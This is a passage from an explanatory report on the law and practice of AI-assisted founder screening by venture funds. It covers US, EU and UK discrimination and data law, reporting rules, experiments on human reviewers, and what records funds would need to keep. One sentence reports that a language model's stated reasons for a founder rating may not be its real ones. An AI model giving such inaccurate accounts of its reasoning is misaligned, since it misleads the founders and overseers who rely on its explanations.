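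The appeals court ruled only on whether the Alliance was likely to win, but its decision is still a precedent for federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to equity, because a share purchase is more obviously a contract than a grant contest is. A fund that invests only in founders of one race would therefore be at serious risk in those states. A fund that searches more widely for Black founders and judges everyone by the same criteria is much safer. A programme for women of every race is also much safer, since Section 1981 does not cover sex.

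The contest rules were enough to prove intent against Fearless because they named the race of the people who could enter. A screening model that passes 3% of Black founders and 6% of white founders has no such rule to use as evidence. Section 1981 therefore stopped an open attempt to reduce a disparity, but it would be very hard to use against a hidden bias that widens one. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capital Firms Caught in the Middle of DEI Legal Fights* (2024) describes legal risk both for firms that back more diverse founders and for firms that keep sending most of their money to white men. After the ruling, the legal risk of backing more diverse founders looks larger.

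Lending is no longer an easy way to avoid these restrictions. When the case ended, Fearless announced a $200 million fund to make loans of $5,000 to $250,000 to "under-resourced founders". Regulation B has long allowed special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. But the 2026 rule forbids lenders to define those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex, so a loan programme reserved for Black women would not qualify today.

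### California's reporting law

Some states have laws that could reach investors more directly. California's Civil Code forbids a business to refuse to buy from or contract with a person because of race, sex and certain other traits. New York's Human Rights Law similarly bans refusing to trade, and Eisenberg & Baum think women founders may be able to use it. On a plain reading, declining to buy shares from a founder because she is a woman would break both laws. But California courts require intent, so California's law would not cover the use of a neutral feature with an unequal effect. ACT | The App Association says states seldom enforce such laws fully.

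California also tried to make venture firms publish figures on the founders they fund. Its Fair Investment Practices by Venture Capital Companies Law, passed in 2023 and amended in 2024, requires firms to register with the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation and file a report every year. Firms must offer founders a survey that covers race, ethnicity, gender identity, disability, sexual orientation and veteran status, among other things. Founders may decline to answer, and the reports give only combined, anonymous results.

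The law also covers firms outside California. A firm must report if it has its headquarters or a significant office in the state, according to Baker Donelson's *California's Fair Investment Practices by Venture Capital Companies Law Imposes New Registration*. Foley & Lardner's *California Rolls Out New Venture Capital Diversity Reporting Requirements* (2026) also lists firms that invest in Californian companies or take money from Californian investors. A London fund with one Californian company in its portfolio could therefore have to report.

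Firms were to register by 1 March 2026 and file their first reports, on investments made in 2025, by 1 April. As of February, the department had not opened the online portal for registering or reporting, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *California Fair Investment Practices by Venture Capital Companies Law* (2026). On 17 March it suspended the law, and Cooley's *DFPI Suspends Implementation, Enforcement of California's VC Companies Diversity Reporting Program* (2026) confirms that firms no longer had to meet the April deadline. The department's announcement, quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *California DFPI Pauses VC Diversity Reporting*, cites stakeholder comments and keeps the suspension in place until the regulations are final. Once the department formally starts writing them, it has one year to finish, according to Morrison Foerster's *California's Mandatory Diversity Reporting for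 VC Fund Managers Starts March 1, 2026*.

Even when in force, the law would not reveal a biased screen, because its reports, like Social Capital's figures, cover only founders who received money. A fund that backed two companies led by women and eight led by men would file the same report whether women led 100 of its 1,000 applicants or 400.

### Automated decisions in "financial or lending services"

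Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It regulates software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations about an individual, and founder scores fit this description well. But it applies only if the software materially influences a "consequential decision". These include decisions on a consumer's access to a financial or lending service, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*.

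A fund can argue that it is buying shares in a company, so it provides no service to the founder as a consumer, and that its own clients are its limited partners. This is stronger than the founder's argument that raising money is a financial service in the ordinary sense. The full list of covered areas in Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* also includes insurance, healthcare and housing, but not investment. If a court did apply the new law to equity investment, small funds would have to comply too because, as Alston & Bird point out, the law has no exception for small businesses. Even then, the founder would gain only notice and a chance of human review, not a claim for discrimination.

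From January 2027, California's privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions about financial or lending services. The regulations define these services as loans, money transfers, deposit accounts, cheque cashing and instalment plans, which excludes equity investment.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act classes software that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings) as high-risk. That category does not include a score that decides whether a company gets equity, because a company is not a natural person and equity is not credit. Software that checks a founder's personal credit before a bank lends to her would be covered.

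Founders have a slightly better argument under another entry in the Act's list. Its heading covers employment and "access to self-employment", but the text below it refers to recruiting and selecting people. An accelerator that picks individuals for a paid programme comes closer to fitting that text than a fund that chooses companies.

European equality law is more promising, at least on paper. A 2010 directive on self-employed people bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in starting or expanding a business, in both the public and private sectors. However, it protects only the self-employed, and national law may not count a founder employed by her own company as self-employed. Two other directives ban discrimination by race and by sex in services "available to the public". A bank's business loans are such a service, but a private fund that chooses a few companies a year can argue that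 its investments are not available to the public.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 raises the same difficulty. It forbids direct and indirect discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public or a section of it. A UK fund with an open application form looks more like a service provider than one that invests only through introductions. If a court agreed, a rejected founder could rely on unequal pass rates, and the fund would have to show that its screen was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A founder might therefore win under UK and EU law without proving intent, which neither Section 1981 nor the Californian rule allows.

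### What funds owe, and to whom

General partners owe legal duties to the limited partners whose money they invest. A limited partner can sue over a conflict of interest or a breach of the fund agreement, but a rejected founder cannot sue on those grounds. If a biased screen made a fund miss good companies, its limited partners would have a grievance, but poor judgement alone is rarely a breach. Limited partners can also ask for data on founders as a condition of investing, which gives them more influence over a fund's screening than any rejected founder has.

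Once an investor joins a startup's board, it owes duties to the company and its shareholders, usually including the founder. *Capital Discrimination* (Lipton, 2021) finds that even then, courts often fail to address discrimination against women as owners and investors. It proposes new legislation and a broader view of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in another's interest. A broader duty would help founders whose companies already have investors, but not those rejected at the first screen.

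### Should the law cover equity?

Those who want new rules argue that the market has not improved diversity enough on its own. Private companies set their own governance terms, and diversity matters only if founders or investors make it a priority. A law professor argues on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) that this freedom has done little for women and minorities in startups. Patel (2023) doubts that firms will publish data voluntarily and wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require it. *Disrupting Venture Capital* (Houser and Kisska-Schulze, 2023) proposes incentives, penalties and AI itself as remedies.

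It is also hard to explain why a woman should have a legal remedy if a firm refuses her a venture loan because of her sex, but not if the same firm refuses her equity for that reason. Lenders exercise judgement too, and equity matters more to a startup that cannot yet repay a loan.

One argument for leaving investors outside discrimination law is that choosing a long-term partner takes personal judgement, which a court would have no standard to check. Most funds also make so few investments a year that a disparate-impact rule for final decisions would mostly penalize them for chance differences. Fear of lawsuits could lead funds to rely again on introductions from people they know, because a fund that never collects outside applications has no selection rate to defend.

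Critics of new rules can add that the evidence of unfairness is mixed. *Sex & Startups* (Frankenreiter, Gillis and Talley, 2026) finds that women founders get worse terms on dividends and board seats but better terms on profit participation and veto rights. This weakens the claim that investors treat women worse at every step, but it is little evidence of how they screen founders, since the study can only compare terms for founders who got a deal.

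The objections to regulation are strong for the final investment decision but much weaker for the initial screening, where software assesses enough founders to test for differences between groups. A narrow rule could require funds that screen automatically above a certain volume to report selection rates by group at their actual cut-off, without regulating the investment committee's decisions. The main difficulty would be missing data on the race and sex of founders whose information was scraped. California's survey could not supply this data because it goes only to founders who have already been funded.

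## Human review, explanations and redress for rejected founders

Discrimination law seldom covers equity investment, so rejected founders have to rely on the fund checking its own software and on whatever they can make it disclose. Funds usually say that a person makes the final decision. This human review helps the small share of founders whose applications reach a partner, but nobody reviews the applications that score below the cut-off.

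In the earlier example of a calibrated score, a partner with perfect judgement could have thrown out the 239 weak files the model passed but could not have recovered the 92 future successes the model rejected.

Some investors told Hellmann and colleagues in interviews that people need to audit the filter itself, especially for very young companies, where automated filters can be too strict and shut out unusual founders. Such an audit means reading some of the files the software rejects, not just approving the ones it passes.

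### How reviewers respond to a biased recommendation

A founder whose file reaches a person may still not get an independent judgement. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in hiring with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded every trial in which someone picked that candidate, so the results come from people who were paying attention.

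Participants made their first choice without help. They then saw recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Some sets of recommendations favoured neither group, some favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had in a simulation, and some always favoured one group. Because participants had to pick three people, every choice contained a white or a non-white majority. The table gives the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

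| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | How often participants picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Leaning towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Leaning towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the software's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it about a tenth of the time when it was extreme. Even among people who rated the recommendations as poor, the share picking mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the software always favoured non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

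The experiment probably overstates how far an investor would follow a score. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and they had no stake in the result. At a fund, their situation most resembles that of an analyst working through a long ranked list, rather than a partner who meets a founder several times.

Recruiters doing their real jobs behaved differently in a Danish study. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates to a recruiter, who can use the list or search the database of more than 180,000 CVs instead. They compared the rate at which recruiters contacted women with the rate for men, much like an impact ratio.

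If recruiters had contacted only the candidates at the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.79 among the people they chose from the list and 0.81 when they skipped the list and searched. Recruiters who used the list and then searched reached 0.85 overall. The candidates they found in that search had the highest ratio, 0.88, so much of the correction came from people the software had not listed.

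Recruiters decided when to use the list, and they may have used it for different kinds of vacancy. The ratio also compares the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, not just those who were qualified, so a higher ratio does not prove that recruiters chose better. Still, the Danish recruiters had advantages that the American participants lacked. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, could not see names, photographs or sex, and could consider candidates outside the list. A partner who receives only the founders above a cut-off cannot consider the others.

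Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI.

### What a useful review would need

Funds could borrow California's test for human involvement in automated decisions. Under the state's upcoming privacy regulations, which will not cover equity investment, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A partner who sees only a shortlist would not meet this test for any founder left off it.

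A review also takes time. Participants in the American experiment had about a minute per résumé, while Sapphire's analysts needed 44.7 minutes per application. A reviewer's authority depends partly on office habits. If analysts have to write a memo to overrule the score but not to accept it, they will usually accept it. Some firms in the Oxford study already record partners' reasons and compare them with the model's recommendations, and firms could do the same for rejections.

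The easiest way to review rejected cases is with a blind sample. Suppose a fund mixes 30 files that its model rejected with 30 that it passed, hides the scores, and asks an analyst which founders deserve a meeting. Reading the files takes about 45 hours. If the analyst picks as many from the rejected files as from the others, either the cut-off or the analyst is doing little to identify promising founders, and the fund needs to find out which. One sample gives only a rough estimate. If the analyst picks three of the 30 rejected files, the share they would pick from all rejected files could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A fund that repeated the exercise every quarter would have a usable estimate after a few years, and sooner if it changed its model less often.

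### Automated decisions in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a founder's career history. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

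In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The ruling rejected scoring companies' argument that only their customers made the decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When a refused loan applicant asked about the data behind their score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank was treated as making the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would deny having decided anything.

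In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending the formula would not be enough, because few people could follow it. One acceptable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

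A two-sentence explanation of that kind would tell Ines Duarte, the fictional pharmacist who scored 65.4 against a cut-off of 68, what to do. If she really was head of medicines supply and her online profile is out of date, correcting it would restore her founder rating to 55 and raise her score to 67.2, still below the cut-off. If she also found an outside source for her market estimate, her score would be 68.2 and she would pass.

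The same explanation would not show how the language model arrived at the founder rating of 55. Anyone can recalculate the weighted average, but the model's stated reasons for the rating may not be the real ones, as the résumé tests with Claude showed. Participants in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) rated explained AI feedback as fairer than the usual methods of recruitment, but this finding concerns applicants' perceptions, and a biased system could seem just as fair to them.

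### A founder score bought from a database

Suppose Duarte lives in Lisbon, and a data vendor scrapes her profile, scores her as a founder and sells the score to funds that read only files above a threshold. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the vendor itself could be making an automated decision about her. None of the exceptions would apply, because she has no contract with the vendor and has not consented, and no statute authorises the score. The vendor would then be breaking the law by selling the score for that use.

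The vendor's best defence is that the effect on the founder is not significant enough. European regulators give refused credit and automated recruitment as examples of significant effects, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on equity investment. If one fund passes over a founder who never applied, the effect is small because she can approach others. But her position is much closer to that of a loan applicant with a bad SCHUFA record if 50 funds buy the same score. The vendor could also argue that it scores companies, not people, which is more convincing for a score based on revenue and web traffic than for one that rates her career.

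Other GDPR rights do not depend on Article 22. A vendor that gets personal data from other sources must normally tell the person within a month what it holds and where it came from, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Duarte could request a copy of her data, have her job title corrected and object to the processing, all for free. She could complain to a regulator if the vendor ignored her, but she would first have to learn that the vendor exists.

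The United Kingdom has loosened its version of these rules. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as ethnicity. A company must still tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British founder could therefore demand that someone review her file, but she could no longer argue that the score is forbidden in principle.

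In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. The draft would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help a lender with an online application form much more than a vendor that has no contract with the founder. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not change Article 22.

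### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders have long had to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule covers business loans, with lighter requirements for companies with revenues above $1 million. A startup turned down by a venture lender can therefore learn, for example, that its cash flow was too low. If the same firm refuses to buy shares in the startup, it does not have to explain why.

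A lawsuit over hiring software could extend a similar right to job applicants. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which scores applicants from 0 to 5 for more than 100 employers. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and dispute their credit files. They do not allege bias. If the court agrees, vendors and employers would owe certifications, accuracy checks, notices and a way to dispute errors, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) puts damages for wilful violations at $100 to $1,000 each, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million.

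The Act defines a reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, to supply reports to others. Eightfold replies that its software is for employers' internal use and analyses information that applicants themselves provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the motion). The complaint quotes Eightfold's own marketing, which lists LinkedIn, Crunchbase and GitHub among its sources. If applicants can prove that those sources feed the scores, Eightfold's defence is much weaker. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, rather than judges applying decades-old statutes.

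In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that supported the applicants' reading, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal does not change the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out. The case has moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by the start of September.

A company that gathers founders' data from many websites and sells it to many funds looks very much like a reporting agency, more so than Eightfold does, but its reports fit the Act's definition less well. A report falls under the Act only if its purpose is to judge someone for personal credit or insurance, for employment, or for another use the Act authorises. Employment means evaluating a person "for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee", and an investor is not hiring the founder.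 The Act also authorises reports for business transactions that a consumer initiates, but this is of little use to a founder whose data was scraped without their initiating anything. Some courts have also held that reports for commercial deals fall outside the Act altogether.

A vendor that sells the same profiles to recruiters and investors would face more legal risk, because the definition of a consumer report includes information that a company collects even partly for hiring. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, such profiles could count as consumer reports, which a reporting agency may supply only for authorised purposes. The vendor might have to keep separate data for its investor customers or stop selling to them.

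Errors matter most when a system accuses a founder of wrongdoing. Hellmann and colleagues describe funds that link founders to past companies and news stories to flag reputational concerns or fraud risk. Such a system could confuse a founder with a fraudster of the same name. Under the Act, a job applicant who loses an offer because of the same mistake in a background check is entitled to a copy of the report and can dispute it. The founder has no such right and will probably never learn of the mistake.

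California residents have somewhat more recourse under the state's privacy law, if the fund or vendor is large enough for the law to apply. The law exempts most publicly available information, which makes up much of a scraped profile. But in 2022 the state's attorney general took the view that companies must disclose the inferences they draw about a person, even from public data, and a founder score is an inference. Since August 2026, registered data brokers have also had to process deletion requests that residents file through a single state website. Deletion may not help a founder, because it may keep investors' searches from finding her.

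### Who could answer for a wrong rejection

Four parties have a hand in a rejection like Duarte's, and each of them knows something the others do not.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Where each fact came from and when it last checked | The profile, and any score it sells |
| Model provider | How it trained the model and how the model did in general tests | The model's behaviour, and when to replace it |
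| Fund | The prompt, the weights, the cut-off and which files people read | Whether and how to use the score |
| Limited partners | The fund's returns and whatever else they ask for | Future money and the terms attached to it |

The parties involved in a rejection can each blame another, sometimes truthfully. Duarte lost points because the vendor had an old job title for her and because the fund's rules capped the credit for claims that only her deck supported. Correcting the title alone would raise her score to 67.2, and removing the cap alone would raise it to 67.1, both below the cut-off. Doing both would raise it to 68.9, above the cut-off. The vendor and the fund can therefore each say that she would have failed anyway, and neither would be held responsible under a legal test based on whether one party's act made the difference.

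The fund is still the best party to hold responsible, because it chose the vendor, the model and the cut-off, and only it can reverse the decision. The vendor should answer for the accuracy of its data, as credit bureaus do. In the United States, a court has let applicants sue Workday as the agent of the employers that use its software, but that theory rests on employment law. Vendor contracts often shift risk to the customer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green warns employers about agreements that cap the vendor's liability at the subscription fee and disclaim any promise of legal compliance. A small fund has less bargaining power than most employers to negotiate such terms.

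Model providers are the hardest to hold responsible for an individual rejection because they supply a general tool, and the same model can favour or penalise a group depending on the prompt. They can reasonably be held responsible for publishing tests and for warning customers before they replace a model.

Limited partners have the most influence, although they have the least information. According to Hellmann and colleagues, they already expect traceable reasoning for the investments a fund makes. They could also ask funds to account for rejections, at least with totals by group.

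### The records an outsider would need

A regulator, researcher or limited partner cannot test a screen using only a list of the companies that passed it. The table lists the records a fund would have to keep for every lead, including the rejected ones.

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The founder's data on the day of scoring, with sources | Errors, old information, and facts that appeared only later |
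| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether swapping a name or school changes the score |
| Category scores, deductions, total and cut-off | Which step caused the rejection |
| Who read the file, for how long, and whether they saw the score first | Whether human review was real |
| Overrides, with reasons | Whether people corrected the model or only copied it |
| Founders' groups, stored separately and used only for testing | Selection rates and impact ratios |
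| Later funding, sales and closures | Whether rejected founders succeeded elsewhere |

The fund has to store the original outputs as well as the prompt, because a provider may retire the model and a language model can score the same deck differently on another day. Storage costs little, since 50,000 leads a year at 100 kilobytes each take up five gigabytes.

Choosing how long to keep the records is harder. California's hiring regulations require four years, but a startup's outcome can take 8 to 12 years to become clear. European law limits how long a company may keep personal data, and holding a file for a decade on someone who never applied is awkward. A fund could delete the names and decks after a few years and keep the scores, groups and outcomes under a code, but it would still need a way to match each code to later news about the company.

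Legal privilege may also keep founders from seeing the results of bias tests. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that bias tests the company prepared at its lawyers' direction may be privileged, but that the underlying data on how the tools performed are not. A fund that ran its tests through a law firm might also be able to withhold the results. An outsider with the raw records could repeat the analysis, which is a good reason to require those records as well as the fund's own report.

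### What disclosure would cost

Founders already tune their websites and profiles to match what they think the software rewards, and explanations would help them do it. The harm depends on the reason given for the rejection. A founder who learns that no outside source supports her market estimate may find one, which improves the file, but if she learns that her "vision" scored 72, she can only change her wording. Funds could explain the factual categories to individual founders and keep the exact weights private, which fits the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling. If a fund cannot explain a category without encouraging founders to write what the software rewards, that category probably deserves little weight in the score.

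Human review can be a burden for small firms. If a fund scores 50,000 leads a year and 2% of the rejected founders ask for a review, it receives almost 1,000 requests. At 44.7 minutes each, they would take one person about 18 weeks. The fund could remove most of this work by limiting reviews to people who actually applied, or to those who point to a specific error. Automatic notices cost almost nothing to send, but a fund may not want to notify 50,000 founders because its competitors could then learn which companies it is watching.

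Legal risk can also make explanations uninformative. A fund that fears lawsuits will have a lawyer write one safe sentence, such as "not a fit at this time", and send it to every rejected founder. Regulation B forbids lenders from giving the vaguest reasons, which is feasible because lenders work from a fairly stable list of criteria. Partners who reject a founder after a meeting often could not write such a list. A screening model's category scores and deductions are already recorded, so a duty to give reasons is easier to meet at the automated stage than at the final one.

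Limiting reviews to applicants would leave out founders like Duarte, who never applied. A fund could publish the names of the databases it buys from at almost no cost, and she would then know which ones to ask to correct her job title.
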